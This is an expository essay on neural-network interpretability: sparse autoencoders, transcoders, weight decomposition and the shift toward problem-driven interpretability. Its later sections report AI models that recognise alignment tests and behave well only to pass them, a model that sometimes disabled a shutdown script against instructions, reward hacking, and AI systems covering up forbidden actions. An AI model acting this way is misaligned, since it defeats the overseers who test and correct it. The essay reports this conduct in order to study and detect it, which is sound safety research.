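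Boge thinks networks have functional concept proxies rather than concepts in the full sense. These are internal structures that serve some of the functions that concepts serve for people but fail in revealing ways. His opening example is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, its predictions were within experimental accuracy for two-thirds of the test cases. Yet a staff member at the protein-folding project Foldit wrote that AlphaFold "hasn't directly increased our understanding" of how a protein's sequence determines its structure.

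A researcher who finds inexplicable features in an accurate network may not know whether they reflect a real pattern or a quirk of the data. Testing the network on data from a different source would help, since a quirk of the original data should stop working there. But passing that test would not make the features easier to understand.

Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so new human concepts appear over time, as "smartphone" did within the last century. A network that tells sweaters from shoes could rely on the shape that defines a sweater, on other cues that people use, such as laces, on cues that people don't use, such as a typical texture, or on accidents of the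 dataset, such as the background.

There is evidence for each. Engineers routinely succeed in reusing parts of a trained network for a new task, which would not work if the network had learned only accidental features. Researchers who computed a direction for gender in one image classifier found that moving along it changed how strongly the network predicted "apron", so that network used a human concept, in a troubling way. Freiesleben relies mainly on the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues as evidence for the non-human concepts. He speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

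One of his cases also shows that some adversarial examples involve concepts that people understand but the model misuses. In a study of loan decisions, researchers could make an applicant eligible by changing the record to say that the person had bought a bird. The model may have learned that people with more pets are more likely to repay their loans, but buying a pet doesn't make anyone more creditworthy.

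### Text that people wrote

None of these experiments tested a language model. The general argument still applies, since language models also learn whatever helps them predict. But a larger share of their features is likely to match human concepts, because people wrote most of the text for other people to understand, and its grammar, topics and intentions are much of what makes the next word predictable. Freiesleben likewise expects models that generate content to represent concepts better than classifiers do, because producing a text or picture requires a richer set of concepts than classifying one.

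The definition of a non-robust feature is also hard to apply to text. We can brighten a pixel by an amount too small to see, but we can't change a word by 1%. A researcher could define a small change as replacing a word with a synonym, or as slightly shifting the numbers that represent the word, and each choice would give a different set of non-robust features.

Still, writers don't know about every pattern in their writing. Nobody decides how often to use the word "of", and a model could combine that rate with dozens of similar ones to guess who is writing or what comes next. Each rate is easy to understand by itself, but the combination may not be, even though it came entirely from human writing. A model may also need features to keep track of its own computation, such as the loop counter described earlier.

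Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think that the gap between human and machine concepts is real for language models and will not close as the models improve. They note that changing one seemingly meaningless word in a prompt can change the response drastically, and that nobody can yet explain why. They also expect the gap to widen once models outperform people, because people don't yet have the concepts behind things they can't do. Neither point shows how large the gap is now. An odd reaction to a meaningless word could come from a useful pattern that people miss, or from a bug like those Nakkiran produced.

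### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose that researchers invent words for the concepts they find. In 2017, OpenAI researchers reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine". With a new name, people are less likely to assume that the neuron tracks exactly what they mean by sentiment, since the two may differ in ways not yet discovered.

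A new word also has to be general enough for people to use often and specific enough to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues compare such words to chess terms: players who share the word "fork" don't have to describe the position each time. They also trained a few new words into a language model as a demonstration.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that we need new words even though a long description in ordinary words may exist for any concept. Without the word "house", they note, we would have to repeat the description every time, and we could not form words like "houseboat". They also argue that a complete map of a model's features would not remove the need for new words, since biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm and still don't understand the worm.

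They acknowledge, though, that naming a concept doesn't explain it. People can refer to a concept they don't yet understand, and a new word will help them only if the concept is close enough to what they already know for them to learn it.

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, so it is a likely place to find ideas that people have missed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from weaker ones. To test whether each candidate could be taught, they trained another network on example positions and checked whether it chose better moves in new positions that involved the same idea. This test removed 97.6% of the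 candidates. A second test compared the remaining candidates with human play to check whether they were new, and removed 27.1% of them.

The researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles with solutions and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then tried again. All four improved, according to the later journal version by Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), who describe the study as preliminary and small. Some of the gain could be due to practice or, with only four players, to chance.

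The result is also weak evidence about machine concepts in general, because the filter had already removed most of the candidates. Those may have included real ideas that were too hard to teach, as well as things that weren't ideas at all. The grandmasters also learned from examples, without names or definitions. Freiesleben argues that a concept becomes fully human only when someone can also communicate about it.

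### Features without meaning that still matter

"No human meaning" can describe three kinds of features. Some may be impossible for anyone to grasp, perhaps because any accurate description would be too long to hold in mind. People could learn others with effort, as the grandmasters seem to have done. And people could grasp some features at once but have no reason to care about them, as with the apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues found.

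It is hard to show that a feature belongs in the first group, because failing to explain it proves only that nobody has explained it yet. Buckner suggests that special training or augmented-reality headsets might let people perceive features they can't perceive now.

The difference affects what researchers should do. A feature is worth teaching only if people can learn it, and a dull feature needs only a short label. If nobody can grasp a feature, researchers can still study its effects, which may be serious. Buckner describes an experiment in which a researcher wore glasses printed with a strange pattern, and a face-recognition network identified her as a male colleague 88% of the time. He also mentions altered stop signs that a vehicle's vision system classifies as yield signs. Pedestrians have good reason to care about the pattern on such a sign, whether or not anyone can say what the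 network detects in it.

A feature's effects can also matter when there is no attacker. Suppose a bank's model adds an applicant's income score to twice the value of a nameless blend, and approves a loan if the total is at least 8. An applicant with an income score of 9 and a blend of −1 gets 9 − 2 = 7 and is refused. Setting the blend to its average value of 0 raises the total to 9, and the bank approves the loan. Without having a name for the blend, an auditor could repeat this for every applicant, count how many decisions change, and check whether the blend leads to more refusals for women than for men.

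So a feature can matter to people even if they can't understand it, though understanding it still helps them decide what to do about it. The auditor's count shows that the blend changes who gets a loan, but not whether the bank should keep using it. The blend might measure a real risk of default that no loan officer has noticed, or it might indirectly measure the applicant's neighbourhood. To tell which, the auditor would have to find out what the blend responds to and why it predicts repayment.

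## The view that only features the model uses should count

The auditor at the bank could study the nameless blend because setting it to zero changed who got a loan. A stricter view counts a feature only if the model uses it in this way. If no later step in the computation depends on a feature, we learn something from finding it about the texts that went into the model, but nothing about how the model works.

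*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 essay by researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this argument. They claim that methods which break down one layer's activations in isolation, including SAEs, will probably find "features of the activations" rather than "features of the model". They define features of the activations, roughly, as the set that describes a layer's activations in the fewest bits. For features of the model, they picture the whole computation as a graph, with a dot for each feature and an arrow wherever one feature helps to compute another. The features of the model are the set that makes this graph simplest, with the fewest arrows and with separate clusters for circuits that do different things.

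Nobody can calculate either set exactly for a large model. A researcher with only a file of activations could still look for a short description of them, but the simplest graph depends on what all the other layers do. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with brains. *Representation with a capital 'R'* distinguishes encoding from functional use within a system, and argues that current methods in both neuroscience and AI often focus on encoding.

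Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, gives two imaginary cases in a post that asks whether SAEs recover what a model has really learned. In one, researchers train a model on a large collection of text that excludes Wikipedia, then train an SAE on the model's activations for texts that include Wikipedia. Heimersheim expects the SAE to find a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, although that style was absent from the model's training data and the model has no direction dedicated to it.

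His other case has consequences for safety. A model plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk, and its deception comes from a broad feature for power dynamics. It has no feature specifically for strategic deception. An SAE trained on these games still finds a latent that seems to stand for strategic deception, because the deceptive moves in the two games happen to lie close together in the activations. Anyone who relies on this latent as a detector will miss deception that comes from the broader feature in other settings.

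### Four ways to find the wrong features

The Apollo essay gives four examples of how the two kinds of feature can differ. In the simplest, a model computes something from two numbers, x and y. All the inputs lie on a curve, but the model treats the numbers as unrelated. Suppose y is always the square of x and the model adds the two. Given (3, 9) it returns 12, and given (3, 5), which is off the curve, it returns 8 by the same steps. A researcher who plotted the activations would see the curve and might think it important, but nothing in the model depends on it. Real text contains far more such relationships than a model of limited size can learn to use, and many of them leave traces in the activations. The essay concludes that fully understanding a model's activations can be harder than understanding the model.

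In another example, the model does use the curve, but divides it up differently from the SAE. The curve winds through ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents covers it in 500 short segments, with only a few latents active at any point. The model represents the same curve with 100 directions, dividing it more coarsely than the SAE in most places and much more finely in a few that matter to later layers. GPT-2 has a curve like this for a token's position in the text, and SAEs trained on the input to its first layer find latents for segments of it. If later layers needed to distinguish the first token from the second but not the 600th from the 610th, the activations alone would not show where the SAE should be precise.

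The essay's third example is about latents for combinations, like the "blue square" latent described earlier. In it, a model represents blue and red squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could have one each for blue, red, square and circle, so that two are active for any object, or one for each combination, so that only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations, although no later layer uses them. Changing the size of the penalty probably won't help, since one active latent is sparser than two at any setting. A researcher could design an SAE that favours separate variables, but the essay calls this cheating, because nobody would know in advance that the model uses them separately.

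SAEs don't always learn combinations. If three colours and three shapes could be present at once, with every pairing counted, nine combined latents would be active but only six separate ones, so the SAE would learn the separate ones. The discussion below the essay includes a general version of this case. It also notes that the sparser set need not match the features the model uses, since the later layers might use the combinations.

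The last example is about by-products of computation. A layer of ten neurons receives a number x and has to produce x², but each neuron can only compute ReLU(ax + b), which is zero up to some point and then a straight line. The layer therefore adds up ten such lines to approximate the curve. A smaller version with three neurons shows what happens:

neurons: ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2)

output: 1 × first + 2 × second + 2 × third

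For x = 3 the neurons hold (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. For x = 2 they hold (2, 1, 0) and the output is 4. The rest of the model receives only the output, so only the direction (1, 2, 2) matters. Adding (2, −1, 0) to the activation for x = 3 gives (5, 1, 1), and the output is still 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. With three neurons, the activation can change along two independent directions without affecting the output, and with ten neurons it can change along nine. Training an SAE on these neurons does nothing to favor the one direction that affects the output.

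Here a researcher could read (1, 2, 2) off the output weights. One commenter pointed out that the direction also appears in the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each neuron changes slightly. But the essay also describes a hypothetical layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons shared with other functions. Every function may have one direction that later layers use and nine that they don't. The nine unused directions would still tend to be active on related texts, so many would seem to almost make sense.

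Braun, Taylor and colleagues had already found a real case in GPT-2 (*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, 2024). Before layer 10, activations vary most along one direction, mainly because their values along it are huge at the first token of each text. When the researchers replaced the value along this direction at every later token with one from an unrelated text, the model's predictions barely changed (a divergence of 0.01, where 0 means identical). Doing the same to any of the other 29 highest-variance directions had a larger effect. A standard SAE still reproduced the direction accurately, and 593 of its latents formed a cluster pointing away from it. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output had two latents in that region.

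### Training on the output

The SAE with only two such latents belongs to a family that Braun and colleagues call end-to-end SAEs. A standard SAE loses marks for failing to copy the activation, whether or not the model needs the missing part. In end-to-end training, the researchers put the SAE's copy in place of the activation, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting predictions with the original ones:

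training loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

Here y is the model's original set of probabilities for the next token, ŷ is the set it produces from the SAE's copy, and KL measures how much the two sets differ. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty. The model's weights stay fixed. If a direction has no effect on the predictions, reproducing it does not reduce the loss.

An end-to-end SAE might, however, preserve the model's output by sending the computation through parts of the later layers that the model wouldn't ordinarily use for that text. Braun and colleagues found signs of this. The activations in later layers differed a lot from the originals, and SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different latents. They therefore trained a third type of SAE, which is also trained to keep the later layers' activations close to the originals. The table compares three SAEs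 on layer 6 of GPT-2 that preserve the model's predictions about equally well.

| Training goal | Latents active per token | Latents in use overall | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve the output and the later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

So about half of the latents that a standard SAE activates are unnecessary for predictions of this quality. The third type was also stable across random starts, and its latents were at least as easy to interpret. Some were also broader, covering "by" in a wide range of contexts where the standard SAE had separate latents for "led by", "killed by" and "directed by". Training the third type took two to three and a half times as long.

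These results are good evidence that standard SAEs devote latents to features GPT-2 hardly uses. But the loss is averaged over ordinary text, so end-to-end SAEs, like standard ones, could miss a rare trigger for bad behaviour, even though the model uses that trigger whenever it appears.

### Transcoders

A transcoder resembles an SAE but has a different task. It receives the input to a feed-forward block and has to predict the block's output, using a few active latents out of many:

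training loss = ‖block(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Each latent z has a direction that it reads from the input and another that it writes to the output, so it describes a step of the computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show how this helps researchers connect features across layers. With SAEs before and after a block, they can find that a feature for Polish surnames set off a later feature in one text, but not whether English surnames would do the same in another. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one is

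(strength of the earlier latent) × (its write direction · the later latent's read direction)

If the strength is 3 and the product of the two directions is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. The strength changes from text to text, but the product stays at 0.5. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents, so using transcoders did not make the latents less interpretable. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers who train SAEs on the output of feed-forward blocks switch to transcoders.

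Checking whether transcoders find a model's own features is hard, because for most models nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by building a small language model whose parts are known. Each of its feed-forward blocks has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at a time, and most of the neurons they examined responded to one clear concept, such as loud noises. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE on one block and compared the directions each found with the directions the neurons actually write, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder's match was far from perfect even though the test favours it, since the block has exactly the form that a transcoder assumes.

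A transcoder can also produce the right output by a method the model doesn't use. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a model that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons per number are enough, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder normally finds this solution. Olah then repeated one list, three 1s followed by zeros, many times in the transcoder's training data. Computing the absolute values separately takes three active latents for this list, but the transcoder learned a single latent that activated on the whole list and produced the answer. The model has no such shortcut, so anyone studying the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the model had memorized the list.

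Olah considers this a more serious error than a poor choice of SAE latents. An awkward description of what the activations contain can still be true, but a wrong account of the computation may fail on new inputs. He fixed the toy case by also requiring the transcoder's output to change as the model's does when the input changes slightly, but he presents the result as preliminary.

Another distortion affects cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small logical model with a known solution, that they can replace a chain of steps with a sum of direct ones. If a model computes B from A and then C from B, the transcoder may match the model's behaviour but show A leading straight to C.

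Transcoders also fail on some of the Apollo essay's own examples. If a block only rotates the plane containing the unused curve, a transcoder will still divide the curve into segments, because it can predict each rotated segment from the original one. The essay acknowledges that ordinary transcoders have this problem and the one about colour and shape, but considers them a step in the right direction because they take in more than one point of the computation.

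### Taking the weights apart

The weights determine everything the model does with an activation, so a more direct approach is to break down the weights themselves. In 2025, Apollo Research introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which largely recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks but needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some of the mechanisms together. Later that year, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented a version that was less sensitive to its settings and recovered known mechanisms better, though still only in small models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a further version, VPD, to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

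VPD splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads one direction from its input and writes along one direction in its output. Suppose one piece reads the first number of the input and writes (0, 2) times that number, and a second piece reads the second number and writes (3, 0) times it. For the input (4, 0), the first piece writes (0, 8) and the second writes nothing. Switching off the second piece therefore doesn't change the output for this input, although it would for the input (4, 1).

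For every piece and every token, a second network estimates how important the piece is, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down so that as few pieces as possible count as important. It also switches off the unimportant pieces, fully or partly, and checks that the model's predictions stay the same. It tries many combinations, including ones that an adversarial search picks to change the predictions most. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removed all the unimportant pieces together could miss them. But the score shifts by 5 when only one is removed, which shows that the model is using both.

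This test also guards against the mistake with colour and shape. Suppose VPD replaced the two pieces that handle colour and shape with one for each combination, and marked only "blue square" as important for a blue square. In some tests the other combinations would stay on, and the output would be too large and point in the wrong direction. SAEs and transcoders divide a mechanism into ever narrower parts when they have room for more pieces, but by the same reasoning VPD shouldn't. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of pieces, it used 6,500 to 7,000 of them each time, while the number of latents transcoders used grew roughly in line with their size.

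In the main run, Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's 24 matrices into just under 10,000 active pieces, of which about 205 were important for any one token. Many have clear roles, such as one in an attention layer that responds to "it" and another that responds to forms of the verb "to be". Most attention pieces are spread over several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, which may explain why studying heads one at a time has been difficult. The researchers also edited a piece involved in emoticons by hand, so that the model would follow a colon with an "o". They say they chose this edit because it looked promising, but standard fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

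The decomposition still loses a good deal. When the unimportant pieces are turned down by random amounts, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 27% of its training. When only the important pieces stay on, it predicts about as well as it did after 8% to 12%, depending on the threshold for importance. The loss is smaller than it looks from these percentages, because late training improves predictions only slightly. An earlier SAE for a single layer of GPT-4 reached only 10%.

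The adversarial tests, which search for harmful combinations of pieces that VPD marks as unimportant, are more worrying. The divergence from the model's normal predictions is 0.83 after 20 rounds of searching and 40.2 after 320, so some of these pieces can together severely disrupt the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think some of this is unavoidable, since even idle circuits add a little noise that an adversary can exploit, and they don't know how much robustness a good decomposition needs.

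VPD also preserved predictions better than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but not when both had the same training goal. Transcoders still tended to do badly on goals they hadn't been trained for, whereas VPD did well. Applying VPD to a whole language model is real progress, since researchers had applied earlier versions only to toy networks and a single layer of GPT-2. It does not yet show that anyone can find the features a large model uses, because the largest current models have thousands of times as many weights as the one tested.

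### What the variables refer to

Even with a perfect decomposition of the weights, people would still need to know what the network's inputs and outputs represent. A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* objects that someone who knew everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, but not what A and B are, would have no idea whether it is safe. Suppose a network rejects an item whenever 2a − b is greater than 0. If a is the number of bruises on an apple and b is its size, the network is harmless. If a is a job applicant's number of children and b is her years of experience, a network with the same weights discriminates against parents.

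The objection has less force for language models, because their weights include a table that links each pattern of numbers to a token. Dunefsky and colleagues used such a table to work out which tokens would most strongly activate one GPT-2 transcoder latent, without running the model on any text. The top results were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which a reader who knows European surnames can recognize as surname endings. But that knowledge comes from outside the model, and the method is less informative about later layers, where a feature may depend on a whole paragraph.

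The weight-based methods also rely on data. With VPD, researchers identify the important pieces by running the model on a large collection of text, and work out what a piece does by reading the passages where it is important. Olah adds that many different sets of weights can produce the same function, and that researchers need information about typical inputs to tell from the weights how the neurons will behave. So whether a model uses a feature depends partly on the texts it receives and on how far ahead the researcher looks, since some features help only with words that come later.

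### Considerations the model lacks

The same commenter asks how anyone would detect a concept or value that a model ought to have but doesn't. No improvement in interpretability methods would solve this problem, because they can only show what the model is doing. Suppose a model recommends doses of medicine without considering whether the patient is pregnant. A complete and accurate list of the features it uses would include age, weight and symptoms, but nothing on the list would show that pregnancy was missing. A doctor would notice the gap because doctors know what the model should consider.

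Once somebody has thought of pregnancy, they can easily test its effect by changing that one fact in the prompt and seeing whether the dose changes. The commenter considers having researchers list every change that ought to affect a model and check each one, but thinks the list would be far too long to write. The difficulty is worst for considerations that nobody has thought of yet, which a study of the model was supposed to reveal.

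The view that only used features count has trouble with cases where the feature an auditor most needs to know about is one the model doesn't use. It is reassuring to find that an applicant's sex has no effect on how a model scores job applications, but alarming to find that pregnancy has no effect on which medicine a model recommends. A supporter could reply that the view is about how to explain a model's workings, and that judging the model is a separate task. That seems right, but it means the explanation alone isn't enough to identify which features matter to people.

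### Where the two sides agree

When a critic suggested that the essay contained no conclusive argument, the Apollo authors agreed, and pointed out that the title includes the word "may". They also doubt that any method public at the time dealt with all four examples. VPD came later, and Bushnaq and colleagues are similarly cautious about it. They wanted a simple description of the model's computation, but they had no good measure of how simple a computation is, so they settled for a short description of the weights in use.

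The critics accept that activations can contain patterns the model ignores, and that one layer on its own is not enough. Several think this is manageable, because researchers can find a candidate feature first and then use ablation or steering to check whether the model uses it. Researchers have since begun to measure the gap between what models encode and what they use. One critic adds that knowing which human concepts a model represents would be a great success, even without knowing whether it treats "red square" as one feature or two.

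The authors answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which also contain everything the model represents, but in a form that doesn't match how the model uses it. They argued that finding the right form is the whole task. The critic replied that an imperfect translation is still worth having, because people can read "red" and "square" but can't read a list of neuron values. This reply is persuasive if the latents are readable, which the critic also doubted.

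Heimersheim accepts a more modest use of SAEs, to describe activations and steer models. When SAEs are used this way, he wouldn't expect their latents to match the model's own features. He asks for further evidence only when researchers claim to have found the features the model itself uses to represent the world.

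## The view that the purpose of the study decides which features matter

The fourth view extends Heimersheim's point about SAEs to features. It holds that which features matter depends on what the researcher wants to know. The feature for texts about cats was no use to the hiring model's auditor, but it would be a sensible place to start for someone investigating why a chatbot kept recommending cat products to dog owners.

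It is hard to dispute that a feature's relevance depends on the question being studied. People disagree about the advice that usually comes with this view, which is to start from a problem and explain only the features that are relevant to it. Someone could accept the view and still reject the advice, because researchers may not yet know which questions to ask.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave this advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team had been trying to reverse-engineer whole networks but was disappointed by the results. SAEs still left sizeable errors, and networks often compensate when a researcher disables one part, which makes the results of ablation hard to interpret. Meanwhile, models had begun to behave in ways worth investigating in their own right, such as scheming and acting differently when tested. The team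 now works on problems it considers essential to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

Researchers still dispute the premise that complete understanding is out of reach. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If Cammarata is right, researchers have less need to be selective, although a complete explanation would still contain many features irrelevant to any given question.

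### The model that recognized its tests

Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing alignment tests, which look for harmful or dishonest conduct, and unexpectedly found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. This happened because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

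A team led by Jack Lindsey then steered the model away from this awareness. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the statement came out, describes the method as subtracting the activations for two contrasting prompts:

direction = activation for "you're in a test" − activation for "you are talking to a real user"

With this direction subtracted from its activations, the model misbehaved at a rate of about 8%.

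Most of the features in a model like Sonnet 4.5 could not have explained the 0%. Anthropic wanted to know how the model would treat real users, but could only watch how it behaved in tests. A feature for French text or open brackets works the same way in both settings, so it gives no reason to expect the model to behave differently with real users. Awareness of being tested is stronger in tests, and the steering showed that it affected the model's behavior. It would be just as relevant to almost any other question that people answer by testing a model, including whether a hiring model treats men and women alike. It would probably be incidental to someone who wanted to know why the model misspells a surname.

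The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves with real users. It may be too low, because the subtraction only partly removed the problem. It may also be too high, because steering can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues call it a core difficulty to verify that a change in behaviour comes from the loss of test awareness. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the two prompts produce the activations (5, 2) and (1, 3). The direction is then (4, −1), and subtracting it turns an activation of (6, 4) into (2, 5). If the first number tracks test awareness, the steering has reduced it as intended. But the second number has risen from 4 to 5, and if it is related to the model's caution, the steering has changed that too. One check is to subtract random directions of the same length. If misbehaviour rises just as much, the result has little to do with test awareness.

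Whatever the true rate, Anthropic could no longer treat the 0% as reassuring, and it learned this with very little understanding of the model. Nanda said that the field's more ambitious work had been useless for this task, and SAEs, which researchers had hoped would find cleaner directions for concepts, did no better than the single pair of prompts.

### Proxy tasks

Researchers can easily choose a purpose so vague that any finding seems to serve it. Nanda and colleagues therefore want each project to have two goals, a North Star and a proxy task. The North Star is a stepping stone towards AGI going well. The proxy task is an objective test that researchers can run on today's models to measure progress towards the North Star.

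In the Sonnet case, the researchers' larger hope was to evaluate how well aligned future models are. Their North Star was to stop models from acting differently when tested, and their proxy task was to try to suppress one test-aware behaviour in a present-day model. Nanda and colleagues consider a proxy task good if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star.

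A proxy task can also test how well researchers understand a model. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. A researcher who thinks that a model refuses harmful requests through a single direction can predict that ablating the direction will stop the refusals, then test that prediction.

Nanda and colleagues also recommend starting with the simplest methods, which sometimes means not looking at features at all. Their team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems and was told that it would be shut down before it had finished them. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two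 conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied. They had planned to try more elaborate methods, but stopped because this had answered their question.

### What DeepMind learned from its SAEs

The emphasis on proxy tasks came from the team's experience. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and at first it measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. This showed that SAEs could work on large models, but Nanda and colleagues think they learned little else from it in the first six months. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could say how much it helped to make the error somewhat smaller.

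The team then looked for a practical task at which SAEs ought to have an advantage, and chose detecting whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. In results reported in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared ordinary linear probes, which use the whole activation, with probes that use only a few SAE latents. They expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents is less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

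The researchers used 4,046 prompts to train the probes on a chat model from Google's Gemma 2 family. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocuous, such as the number of words in it. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different innocuous requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

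The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that read a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. SAE probes that read about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when it read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

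Smith and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may have no basic feature for harmful intent, in which case the ordinary probe was combining many other features, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. For someone who only wants to catch harmful requests, it makes little difference which is right. It also doesn't matter whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads, because an accurate monitor that takes little compute is useful either way. For that purpose the feature is relevant, though the stricter view, which counts only features the model uses, might leave it out.

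One task on one family of models is limited evidence against SAEs, and Smith and colleagues say they would not have changed course because of it alone. They also point to other groups' poor results with SAEs, on steering and on making models forget unwanted knowledge. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes in difficult conditions, including scarce data and very uneven classes, and found no consistent advantage over simple methods. Their study isn't fully independent of Smith and colleagues' work, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan contributed to both.

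SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and a probe could have told them apart by differences in formatting, such as brackets at the end. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well.

DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority after this, but didn't call them useless. Nanda says they are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model. For instance, SAEs had helped to reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. When researchers already know which concept they want, he says, linear probes and steering do better. So the choice of method also depends on the purpose of the study.

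### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had proposed the complete catalogue of features, has since moved in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the team's earlier focus as a long-term attempt to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the preceding year, the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work that is likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

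The team now focuses on detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize from their training, including work that describes a model's thinking at levels other than small components.

Lindsey attributes the change mainly to what models now do. Developers have relied on a model's output and written reasoning to catch problems, as DeepMind's researchers did in the shutdown case, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they had been told not to take.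 After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time and which parts of the situation influenced it. Answering those questions requires studying particular features, and Anthropic needs the answers long before anyone could finish a full decomposition.

One of the team's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. To do this, it calculates how small changes in an activation affect the model's later results, averaged over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that works mostly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. They report, as a preliminary result, that it better reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

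Other companies also start from particular problems. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is about models that get high scores by exploiting the way their work is graded instead of doing the task. Goodfire's researchers found an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and trained probes to detect it. They needed to know that reward hacking was a problem, but they didn't need to explain everything else in the model.

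### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

One objection to proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize for it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

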